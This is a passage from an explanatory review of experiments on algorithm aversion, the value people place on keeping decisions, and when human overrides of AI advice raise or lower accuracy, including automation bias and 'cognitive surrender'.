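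Students who saw the detailed reasoning gave an average rating of 3.73, compared with 3.84 for the others. Both groups had the same authority over the decision, so the explanations changed only how it felt. Margondai and colleagues suggest that a long list of reasons makes people feel the AI has already done the thinking and they are only approving its choice. Similarly, in the flight experiment described earlier, people who merely engaged a heading chosen by a computer felt less that they had caused the result.

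The effect was small, however. Ratings were lower with the detailed reasoning in all six scenarios, but significantly so in only two. Among students who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity, ratings were slightly higher with the detailed reasoning. When the researchers asked afterwards about autonomy in working with AI generally, the two groups gave almost identical answers. The students were also imagining decisions rather than making them. At most, the result is a reason not to assume that explaining an algorithm's answers has the same effect as letting people adjust them.

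### Trust after mistakes

People are most averse to an algorithm after it has gone wrong, so choosing it once doesn't mean they will still trust it then. In Study 4 of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 818 people made two rounds of ten exam forecasts. In the first round, the researchers required some people to accept the model's forecasts, let others move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and let the rest change them as much as they liked. People who could make changes were more satisfied with the process, and those with the 10-percentile limit were about as satisfied as those with no limit.

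Everyone then learned how large their errors had been. Only the people with the fixed model became significantly less satisfied and less confident, although their forecasts had been slightly more accurate than the others'. They also had less confidence in the model than in themselves, while people who had been able to make changes had more confidence in the model.

In the second round, people could choose their own method, and the most popular choice in every group was to use the model and change its forecasts. But having been able to change the forecasts in the first round apparently made people more willing to leave them alone. 30% of those who had been able to change them now chose not to, compared with 12% of those who had the fixed model.

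This is encouraging if the model is good, as this one was. But if a model is bad, confidence that hardly changes after people see how well it performed could be harmful, because being able to adjust its answers might keep them using a program they should stop using. The study can't show how often this happens, because every participant worked with the same fairly accurate model.

Control may affect trust differently when exercising it is a chore. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments in which people had to review a system's answers one after another. The first involved 107 people and a simulated system that supposedly drew boxes around human faces in photographs. Its accuracy was fixed at 80%. Some people only marked each answer right or wrong, while others also had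 to correct the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones.

People who corrected the boxes were more inclined to think that the system had got worse over the three rounds. They also tended to rate it as less accurate, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant, and trust did not differ significantly. According to the paper's summary, corrections lowered trust, but the firmer evidence for that comes from a 2020 study by the same researchers. The new experiment reuses some of that study's data. Honeycutt and colleagues think people remember the mistakes better than the correct answers because correcting a mistake takes time and attention.

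The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that most influenced its decision. Some people could replace these with the words they found most relevant, which is partly a matter of opinion. Having this option had no significant effect on trust or on how accurate people thought the system was. In both experiments, people with and without the option came to believe the system was improving, although its accuracy stayed the same.

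Honeycutt and colleagues take this to mean that correcting plain errors makes people think worse of a system, whereas shaping it to match their own views does not. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Only the text system showed reasons for its answers, and nobody directly varied how subjective the task was.

In the face experiment, the researchers told some participants that the system would update itself from their feedback, but this made no significant difference to trust or perceived accuracy. They added a 45-second pause between rounds to make the updates believable. The system never actually changed, so we don't know whether visible improvement would have had an effect.

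In all three experiments, people had to give whatever feedback their version of the task required, whereas in the forecasting experiments they could leave every number alone. A grocer who may change a program's bread order and one who must fix it every evening both have control, but the second is reminded every day that the program gets things wrong.

### More use without more accuracy

People can use an algorithm more without becoming more accurate, as Study 2 of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* shows. Its 1,040 participants forecast the ranks of American states, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers in 2011. They could choose to use a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. Of the people who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use it. Of those who could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts, 77% chose to use it, but this group was no more accurate than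 the first.

There were two reasons. First, people who could replace forecasts made large changes, averaging 4.2 ranks over the 10 forecasts they could alter. Those who could move every forecast by up to 5 ranks changed them by only 1.8 on average, and their errors were somewhat smaller than with the fixed model. Second, the people who still refused the model when they could make changes were unusually poor forecasters. A supplementary study with similar freedom to replace forecasts also found that people used the model more but were no more accurate.

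The trade-off can be written as a formula. Let *u* be uptake, the share of people who use the model. Let *m* be the model's average error, *h* the average error of people who forecast without it, and *a* the error that users add by changing its forecasts. The average error across everyone is then

*u*(*m* + *a*) + (1 − *u*)*h*.

When the forecasts are fixed, nobody can change them, so *a* is zero. Call the uptake in that case *u*₀, and the uptake when people can make changes *u*₁. Subtracting one average error from the other shows that adjustability reduces the overall error when

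(*u*₁ − *u*₀)(*h* − *m*) > *u*₁*a*.

The left side is the gain from people who switch from unaided forecasts to the model's only if they can adjust them. The right side is the loss from adjustments by all users, including those who would have accepted the model as it was.

In Study 1, the share of people who chose to use the model rose from 32% to 76% when they could adjust its forecasts, which were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Suppose, for illustration, that people forecasting alone are off by 23. Each person who switches to the model then reduces their error by 5.5 percentiles, so the increase in use lowers the average error across everyone by 0.44 × 5.5, or 2.42 percentiles, if users leave the forecasts unchanged. Because only 76% of people use the model, their changes could add up to about 3.2 percentiles (2.42 ÷ 0.76) to their average error before adjustability does more harm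 than good.

If instead 90% of people would use the fixed model and 95% would use the adjustable one, the gain is only 0.05 × 5.5, or about 0.28 percentiles. People's changes could then add at most about 0.3 percentiles of error before cancelling that gain.

In the second round of Study 4, people who used the model alone were off by 18.2 percentiles on average, and those who could move its forecasts by up to 10 were off by 17.9, which is not significantly different. People who could change the forecasts freely were off by 20.25, about 2 percentiles more than the model alone, and people who relied on themselves were off by 24.5. People chose their own method, so some of these differences may be due to who chose which one. Taken at face value, the results suggest that free changes would still be worth allowing if they raised the share of people using the model from 32% to 76%, but not if they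 raised it from 90% to 95%. Allowing only small changes would do little harm in either case.

The same calculation works roughly for the airline and bicycle experiments.

| Case | Uptake, fixed | Uptake, adjustable | Gain for each person won over | Most that changes may add | What they seem to have added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam results, new tool (unaided error assumed) | 32% | 76% | 5.5 percentiles | 3.2 percentiles | – |
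| Exam results, established tool (invented) | 90% | 95% | 5.5 percentiles | 0.3 percentiles | – |
| Airline passengers, any 10 forecasts replaceable | 47% | 77% | 2.4 ranks | 0.9 ranks | About 0.9 ranks |
| Bicycle hire, changes of up to 50 | 51% | 74% | 99 bikes | 30 bikes | About 5 bikes |

In the bicycle task, the fixed group's average error of 128.3 implies that people working alone were off by about 179 bikes, compared with 80 for the model. If people in the adjustable group were equally inaccurate on their own, their changes added only about 5 bikes to the model's average error, well below the limit.

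The airline figures show a weakness in the formula, which treats everyone who works alone as an equally good forecaster. People who refused the fixed model were off by 7.7 ranks on average, and those who refused the adjustable one were off by 9.0. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people won over by adjustability must have been the better forecasters among the refusers, with an unaided error of about 6.7. Each of them therefore gained about 2.4 ranks by switching, rather than the 3.4 that a simple comparison would suggest. The gain from adjustability depends on the unaided error of the people who switch, and they may be the ones who need the model least.

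### AI that people already use

Many AI systems no longer need to attract users. In Margondai and colleagues' experiment, 92% of the students used AI tools daily or weekly. When everyone would use a system whether or not they could adjust it, *u*₀ and *u*₁ are both 1 and the left side of the inequality is zero. Adjustability can then improve accuracy only if people's changes improve the answers, for instance because the grocer knows about a street fair that the program has no data on.

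However, high use today doesn't prove that this is the case. *u*₀ should be the share of people who would keep using the system if they could no longer change its answers. A forecasting program that 95% of grocers use with an adjustment box might lose half of those users without it. A company could estimate *u*₀ by removing the box for a random group of customers.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, show what happens when using a model more doesn't improve accuracy. They gave 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students, the same exam-forecasting task and forecasts from the same model, but the alternative to the model was another person's forecasts instead of the participant's own. They selected the human forecasts so that these never differed from the model's by more than 2 percentiles, and told participants that both sources were equally accurate on average.

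When people had to accept the forecast they received, they chose the model 66% of the time. This rose by 7 percentage points when they could change the forecasts. Even 66% is far above the 32% in Study 1, although participants again knew that the model made mistakes. People may therefore be more attached to their own judgement than averse to algorithms, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

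Being able to make changes also made people more confident in the forecasts they submitted. Their average confidence was 48 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 41 when they could change nothing. But their forecasts were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4.

This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments. The two sources were equally accurate (*h* equalled *m*), so switching to the model couldn't improve anyone's forecasts, and any changes that added error were bound to lower accuracy. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge this limitation and note that algorithms usually forecast better than people.

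Even if the people who turned the model down had done worse and been off by 23 percentiles, the extra use of the model would not quite have made up for the error that people's changes added. The rise in uptake from 66% to 73% would have offset about 0.5 percentiles of added error, and the changes added 0.6. Uptake might well have been different, though, if the alternative had been worse.

Participants were also bad at finding the forecasts that most needed changing. The researchers counted a forecast as a large error if it was at least 26 percentiles off, as about a quarter of them were. People changed 60% of these and 64% of the rest. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the others. The difficulty of the task probably explains this better than carelessness does. Participants had the same nine facts as the model, so a student whose result was far from what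 those facts suggested would have looked ordinary to them. They also received no feedback to learn from. These results don't show how well people overrule AI when they know something it doesn't.

Participants nevertheless wanted a person to monitor algorithms that make important decisions. When asked how often this should happen, from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they gave an average answer of 75, and over 30% answered 100. Sele and Chugunova suggest that people may not realise human changes can make decisions less accurate, or that they may be willing to give up some accuracy to keep a human involved.

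## How much people will give up to decide for themselves

Sele and Chugunova's participants wanted people to monitor important algorithms, but they gave up nothing by saying so. Economists prefer to see what people will sacrifice for what they want. They use the term "control premium" for the expected gain a person gives up to make a choice themselves.

Keeping a decision doesn't by itself show that someone values control. A grocer who rejects a program that would save £5 a day in wasted bread may like running their own shop, or may believe that they forecast better than the program and so are giving up nothing. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) attribute people's reluctance to use algorithms to several causes that include a desire for agency, moral objections, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and a tendency to forgive human mistakes more readily than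 a machine's. One of their examples is a driver who navigates without an app. That driver may enjoy finding the way, distrust the app or know a short cut.

To separate these motives, let *V*(own) be what a person expects to get by deciding, *V*(delegate) what they expect to get by handing the decision over, and *c* the value they place on deciding as such. They keep the decision when

*V*(own) + *c* > *V*(delegate).

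When a person is indifferent between delegating and deciding for themselves, the two sides are equal, so *c* is *V*(delegate) minus *V*(own). To measure *c*, researchers therefore have to find that point and know how much the person believes each option is worth, even if those beliefs are mistaken.

### From a decision to a pair of lotteries

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used a game between a principal, who starts with the decision right, and an agent, who may receive it. Whoever holds the right picks one of two projects and chooses and pays for a level of effort, which is the project's percentage chance of success. The task requires no skill, so nobody can be overconfident about their ability to do it.

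The principal first states which project and how much effort they would choose if they kept the right to decide. They also state the minimum effort the agent must make for them to prefer delegating. If the agent's effort reaches that minimum, the agent's decision counts. Otherwise, the principal's does. The minimum determines only who decides, so the principal gains nothing by misstating it. If the agent's effort is exactly the minimum, the principal should be indifferent between deciding and delegating.

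Each option is now a lottery with fixed odds and prizes. A principal who keeps the right has some chance of winning a prize, minus the cost of their effort. If they delegate at the minimum, they have a different chance of winning a different prize and pay no effort cost. Later in the experiment, the principals valued both lotteries with no decision right attached. For each lottery, they stated the smallest sure payment they would accept in its place, which economists call the certainty equivalent.

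Principals had already shown that they were indifferent between keeping control and delegating, so the two certainty equivalents would match if they cared only about the payoffs. If the delegation lottery is worth more when both are presented as plain gambles, the difference is the compensation they needed to give up the right to decide.

In an invented example, the principal's favourite project pays them 220 points if it succeeds and 100 if it fails, and they can get a 60% chance of success by spending 36 points on effort. Keeping the decision then gives them a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 136. If they delegate, the agent chooses another project, which pays the principal 190 points or 100 without the principal spending anything on effort. A principal who cares only about average points should delegate once that project has a 40% chance of success, because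 delegating then also averages 136. Suppose this principal insists on 65%. Delegating at 65% averages 158.5 points, so the principal would give up as much as 22.5 points, or 16.5% of 136, to keep the decision.

On average, principals valued the lotteries in which they delegated the decision 16.7% more than those in which they kept control, and a large majority placed some value on the right to decide itself. A dislike of risk can't explain the gap, because principals valued each lottery at the guaranteed sum they considered equally good, not at its average payout. The premium was larger when more money was at stake and when the interests of principal and agent conflicted less. The second result is not what one would expect if people kept decisions mainly for fear of being exploited.

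A different two-stage experiment also found that decision rights have a value of their own. In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann reports that this value depends on the size of the stakes, the risk, and whether people face gains or losses, so no single percentage from these games can be applied to a grocer's bread order.

### Betting on oneself

Most real decisions involve skill, so beliefs about ability matter. To account for those beliefs, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked participants how likely they and a partner each were to answer a quiz question correctly, then had them choose which of the two to bet on. If participants had always followed their own estimates, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time.

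In the experiment described in Owens, Grossman and Fackler's 2012 working paper, each participant, usually a University of Delaware student, saw ten logic questions from their own quiz and ten from their partner's, for 15 seconds each. They estimated the chance that the person assigned each question would answer it correctly. After giving their estimates, they learned that they would make ten choices, each between receiving $20 if they got a particular question right and receiving $20 if their partner got a different one right. For each choice, the screen showed their estimates for the two questions, but not the questions themselves. Everyone then took the quiz.

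A participant who valued control might choose their own question at 50% over the partner's at 55%, but switch when the partner's chance rose to 60%. Their cut-off would be a gap of between 5 and 10 points. If we put it at 7.5 points, they would give up 7.5% of $20, or $1.50, to have the money depend on their own answer. Most participants behaved as if they had a cut-off of this kind. The average cut-off was worth between $0.62 and $1.19, depending on how the researchers treated people who had never knowingly given up money. That is 8% to 15% of what participants could expect to earn from these choices.

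Participants varied widely around this average. On the stricter count, 45 of the 69 participants with a consistent cut-off had no premium, and six had a negative one, meaning they would pay to depend on their partner. The other 18 would give up about $3 each. When the two chances differed by more than 20 percentage points, participants almost always took the better bet, whoever it depended on.

Anyone who chose the lower of the two percentages could see that they were doing so, and Owens and colleagues suspected that this made people reluctant to pay for control. They had another group choose after seeing the two questions, without estimating any chances. This group bet on themselves five percentage points more often than the others, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Their working paper also reports a gap of 3.6 percentage points between people's bets and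 their estimates, compared with 8.5 in the published article. The 8% to 15% range is the same in both.

The premium may be too low for another reason. To reward honest estimates, the researchers sometimes paid participants according to their own quiz answer and sometimes by a random draw. A higher estimate made the quiz answer more likely to count, so someone who disliked leaving the money to chance could have overstated their ability. The researchers would then have counted this wish for control as overconfidence.

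### When the delegate is an algorithm

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, used computer algorithms as the delegates and told participants so. The analysis covers 50 people recruited through University College London. They first spent 120 rounds choosing between two coloured shapes. In half the rounds a correct choice won £10, and in the other half a wrong choice lost £10. The researchers asked them to work out what rules, if any, made some shapes better. No such rules existed, and every participant was right exactly half the time.

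In each of the next 120 rounds, participants could choose a shape themselves or delegate the choice to an algorithm. The algorithm changed every round, and the screen showed its fee and how often it was right. To maximise their money, participants should have delegated in half of the rounds, but they did so in only 29% of all rounds. They kept the choice nearly half the time when they should have delegated, but delegated only about 5% of the time when they should have kept it.

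In the rounds with gains, a person's own choice was worth £5 on average. Participants were indifferent between choosing and delegating only when the algorithm's choice was worth £8.15, so the premium for deciding themselves was £3.15. The average participant, who was guessing, would therefore have delegated to a free algorithm only if it was right about 82% of the time. For losses the premium was £4.18. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had thought people might delegate choices between bad outcomes to avoid regretting them, but found no significant difference between gains and losses.

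In practice, people lost much less than this, because the premium is the most they would give up and deciding for themselves often cost less. They earned about £0.71 less per round with gains, and lost about £0.68 more per round with losses, than they would have with the best possible delegation.

Overconfidence explains some of the premium. At the end, participants estimated that they had picked the right shape 57% of the time. Replacing the true 50% with each person's own estimate lowers the premium to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. But this correction relies on a single question asked after all the choices. A participant who still hoped to work out the pattern halfway through might have thought they had good reason to keep choosing.

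Participants also estimated how often they had delegated when they should have, and on average they were about right. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that people knew they were losing money by keeping control, and participants did have the figures in front of them. However, each person's estimate correlated only modestly with their actual performance (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains), and the correlation for gains could have been due to chance. So some people probably knew how much control was costing them, while others had only a rough idea.

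A premium of £3.15 on a choice worth £5 is 63%, far above the 8% to 15% in the quiz experiment. This difference doesn't show that people will pay more to keep decisions from machines than from other people, because the tasks and the methods of calculation differ, and the shapes experiment had no human delegate for comparison.

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ran two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. They measured each participant's willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better. A dislike of machines can't explain their reluctance to delegate to the human. A further experiment found that people may even be more willing to delegate a moral decision to an AI than to another person.

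This fits Sele and Chugunova's finding that most people chose the model when the alternative was another person's forecasts. People seem to resist giving up the decision more than they care who or what receives it.

### Control against profit, and against a better date

Besides deciding alone or delegating completely, a person may choose between an adviser who leaves them the final say and one who acts without asking. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) studied this choice with conjoint experiments in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*. In these experiments, people compare options that combine several features, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters.

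In the first experiment, 211 people in the UK imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income with the help of a human expert or an algorithm. Each offered a return of either 3% or 21%. Each also either gave advice that the investor could refuse or invested the money automatically. People rated their preference from 1, definitely the expert, to 7, definitely the algorithm. Raising the algorithm's return moved the average rating 2.4 points towards the algorithm, while giving people the final say over its decisions moved the rating by only 0.5 points.

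The second experiment gave 210 people £1 each to invest for real. The return mattered about as much as before, while control made no significant difference. But in the third experiment, which was about choosing a romantic date, control mattered more than accuracy. Giving people the final say moved their ratings 1.7 points towards the algorithm, while raising the accuracy of its matches from 75% to 95% moved them 1.3 points.

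Schaap and colleagues attribute the change to the subject, because what counts as a good date is more personal and much less clear than what counts as a good investment. This seems likely, but the size of the benefit changed as well. Investors could get seven times the return, while the better matchmaker was right in 95 cases out of 100 instead of 75. If one investment had returned 9% and the other 10%, control might have mattered more there too. The stake in the second experiment was also so small that having the final say protected people from very little. And because people gave ratings on a seven-point scale, we can't tell how many percentage points of return they would give up for the final say.

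Here, too, people's wish for control was about as strong with a human as with an algorithm. In the dating experiment, the final say was worth 1.7 points to participants whether a human expert or an algorithm made the match. In the first investment experiment, it was worth slightly more with the human. Participants also slightly preferred the human matchmaker, but that preference was about who helped them and is separate from their wish to make the final decision.

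AI agents that act on a user's behalf make this choice more common. In *Choose Your Agent*, published in February 2026, people negotiated with others and could have an AI advise them, coach them or negotiate for them. Many preferred the adviser, although this preference did not match how well they did with each kind of help. They accepted the extra mental work, and one explained, "I still have full control." The paper calls this a control premium, but only as an interpretation after the fact. It mentions distrust of algorithms as another possible reason, and participants never had to say how much gain they would give up for control.

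### What else could explain the premium

Even after correcting for beliefs, researchers can mistake other motives for the value people place on control. People may enjoy the task, dislike being overruled, or worry about blame. The three experiments that measure the premium address these possibilities in different ways.

| Rival explanation | Bartling and colleagues | Owens and colleagues | Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues |
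|---|---|---|---|
| **Overconfidence** | Excluded: effort fixes the chance of success. | Measured for every question and subtracted. | Measured once, at the end, and subtracted. |
| **Pleasure in the task** | Largely excluded: principals plan their own project whether or not they delegate. | Largely excluded: everyone takes the quiz. | Not excluded: people pick a shape only if they keep the choice. |
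| **Dislike of being overruled** | Not excluded: the agent may choose the other project. | Excluded: the partner answers a question but decides nothing for the participant. | Partly excluded: no person takes over, but the algorithm may pick the other shape. |
| **Blame from others** | Not excluded: the decision also affects the agent's pay. | Largely excluded: the bet affects only the participant's own pay. | Largely excluded: the choice affects only the participant's own pay. |

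A premium remains in all three, so none of these explanations can account for all of the results. But in the working paper by Owens and colleagues, overconfidence explained about two thirds of people's excess bets on themselves, and the control premium explained the remaining third.

Fear of blame may lead a manager to keep a decision, to avoid criticism for trusting a machine, or to hand it over so that somebody else is criticised. Economists have mostly studied the second case, in which people use a go-between to make a harmful decision look less like their own. That would make people delegate more and give up less to decide for themselves. The experiments in which people decided only for themselves are weak evidence about doctors or loan officers, who may have to justify following or rejecting an AI's advice.

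People might also avoid delegating because they don't know how likely someone else is to succeed. Owens and colleagues tested this by telling some participants how confident their partner was. They told others this too, along with how well the partner had done on an earlier quiz and how many people had answered the question correctly. Across all choices, the premium almost vanished in the group with the most information. But most of that fall came from a few people who often bet on their partner at a cost, and the average premium per person, if anything, rose. The researchers conclude that the wish for control is separate from a dislike of unknown odds, although groups of about 30 people are too small to settle the matter.

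Dislike of being overruled is harder to set aside, and perhaps we shouldn't try, since it may be part of what people value in having the right to decide. In an experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, principals kept authority even when this cost them money and often hurt the agent as well. The researchers' main explanation was that people hate being overridden. Neri and Rommeswinkel found that people prefer others not to affect their payoffs. Meemann reports that people who valued decision rights more also preferred self-determination more strongly and, when losses were at stake, disliked interference more.

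*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* proposes that people want to be an author of what happens to them. This would explain why a very small part in a forecast can satisfy them, as with the exam forecasts that people could move by only 2 percentiles. How the grocer's program should place orders depends on the grocer's motive. If the grocer dislikes interference, the program should not place orders without asking. If the grocer wants authorship, contributing something to the order may be enough. A grocer who only wants to avoid being overruled may be happy to let the program order everything they have no opinion about.

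### Paying not to choose

Some people would rather not decide. Experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva, by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, and by Cettolin and Riedl found participants who left a choice between gambles to a randomising device, sometimes at a cost to themselves. A random choice involves no expertise, so they can't have been paying for a better decision. They may have wanted to avoid regret, or the discomfort of choosing between things they couldn't rank.

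Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect people to value choice less, and to value delegation for its own sake, when choosing is unpleasant or they don't want to be responsible. Their experiment gave participants little reason to feel this way, because picking a shape takes a moment and harms nobody. A grocer who has to order 400 product lines at eleven at night has more reason to, and might pay both to keep control of the bread order and to hand off the tinned tomatoes.

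People say they would pay for AI that does work for them. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) reports a November 2026 survey in which the median amount people would pay each month for an AI agent was $8.99 for support at work, $5 for household management or personal finance, and $2 for mental health and emotional support. People who trusted AI more or expected larger savings from it were more likely to be willing to pay. Because an agent saves time and may do the job better, these payments are not a negative control premium. To measure what people would pay merely to avoid deciding, researchers would have to offer people an agent that saved them no time and chose no better than they did themselves.

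## Whether keeping the final say makes decisions more accurate

People who pay to keep a decision may hope for a better decision as well as the satisfaction of making it. Someone who accepts every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI. Overruling it improves accuracy only if the person corrects more errors than they create.

### Counting corrections and new errors

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person reviews the answers and corrects five of the 10 errors, but also changes seven correct answers to wrong ones. That leaves 88 correct answers, two fewer than if nobody had reviewed them.

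If a better AI gets 98 right and the person reviews its answers with the same skill, they correct one of the two errors but spoil between seven and eight correct answers, at the same rate of seven in 90. That leaves about 91 correct answers. The final decisions are better than before, but the review now reduces the number of correct answers by nearly seven instead of two, because there are fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil.

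In general, let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *f* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. The accuracy of the final decisions is

*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

This is higher than *p*, the AI's own accuracy, when

*f* / *s* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person's final say improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 98% of the time, they must be more than 49 times as likely. The reviewer in the example is about six times as likely, so their final say improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 87% of the time.

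| AI's correct answers out of 100 | Errors the person corrects | Correct answers the person spoils | Correct answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 6.2 | 83.8 |
| 90 | 5 | 7 | 88 |
| 98 | 1 | 7.6 | 91.4 |

People may overrule a more accurate AI less often, which protects its correct answers, but its remaining errors may be harder to spot. Some errors also matter more than others. A doctor who overrules the AI to order twelve scans, of which seven are needless and five find cancers it missed, makes fewer correct decisions overall than the AI would have alone, but few patients would object to the extra scans.

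A person who can't tell good answers from bad ones will almost always make a good system worse. Sele and Chugunova's participants couldn't tell the difference, since they changed badly wrong forecasts no more often than other forecasts.

### People and AI together

Researchers seldom count separately how often people correct an AI's mistakes and how often they spoil its right answers, but many have compared people working with AI with people alone and AI alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from such comparisons in 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. (She is not the Kristen Vaccaro who studied social media feeds.) In more than 95% of the human–AI systems they covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

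The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary, so they could combine results from different tasks. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But they did worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. On average, then, it would have been more accurate to let the better of the two do the whole task.

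The results depended on the kind of task. When people had to choose among fixed options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. When they created open-ended work such as text or images, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative tasks often combine parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI does at least as well.

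Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered even more. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One team of researchers ran the same experiment with different tasks, and in two of them the AI was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, but they would have reached 73% by always accepting its answer. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with help, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures.

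Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, keeping the final say is most useful for the people who need the AI least, and there will be fewer of them as AI improves.

The experiments in that review mostly used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the data and update the results. In the October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

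The shortfall has therefore persisted even with much more capable AI. We can't conclude that it has grown from 0.23 to 0.35, because the experiments differ and the margins of error overlap. Only 171 of the new results include a test of the AI alone. The comparison also slightly overstates the shortfall, because picking the higher of two measured scores tends to favour the one raised by chance.

Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. This evidence is exploratory, but the result is plausible, because someone who reviews every answer has more chances to spoil a good one than someone who takes only the parts they do better than the AI.

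### Accepting wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, even when there is evidence against it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied an extreme form they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

In the first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say 10. Two thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Participants could use the chatbot as much as they liked or ignore it.

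People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they didn't consult it. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

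Participants who consulted the chatbot were thus less than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. Even if they had always found the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, their overrides would have made them more accurate than the chatbot only if it was right less than about 73% of the time.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave tested whether rewards and immediate feedback would make people more careful. Some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones rather than just more suspicious of the chatbot.

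However, they still got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong. People with the same pay and feedback got 64.2% right without the chatbot. Bad advice was therefore worse than no advice, even for people who had money at stake and were learning about their mistakes as they went. Because pay and feedback always came together, the experiment can't show which helped.

In a third experiment, time pressure made people even worse at solving puzzles when the chatbot was wrong. Those who used it at least twice got 20.4% of these puzzles right, but only 12.1% when they had 30 seconds per puzzle. The grocer approving hundreds of orders late at night has even less time for each order.

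"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. The wrong answers were ones that tempt people anyway, so some participants who followed them would have made the same mistake alone, and others may have checked the explanation and found it convincing. The 14-point drop below unaided accuracy is therefore a better measure of the damage than the 80% rate at which people followed wrong answers.

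Following an AI can also be sensible. In Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (2026), Shaw says that surrender can improve accuracy and speed, and that the puzzles don't fully show how people use AI elsewhere. If the chatbot had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved as they did in the first experiment, they would have solved about 67% of the puzzles, compared with the 46% they solved alone. Most of the gap between 67% and 90% would have come from people not consulting the chatbot.

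Wrong advice can mislead even experts. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Real systems make far fewer errors, and no patient's care depended on the ratings, so these figures don't measure how often radiologists make mistakes in practice.

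An AI can also mislead people by failing to point something out. In a study of 10 British breast-screening readers, the typical reader detected 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but 39% when using an AI that had missed those cancers.

This weakness may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

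### Rejecting right answers

People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access to it may have asked the wrong questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but nobody measured why they scored so much lower than GPT-4 did alone.

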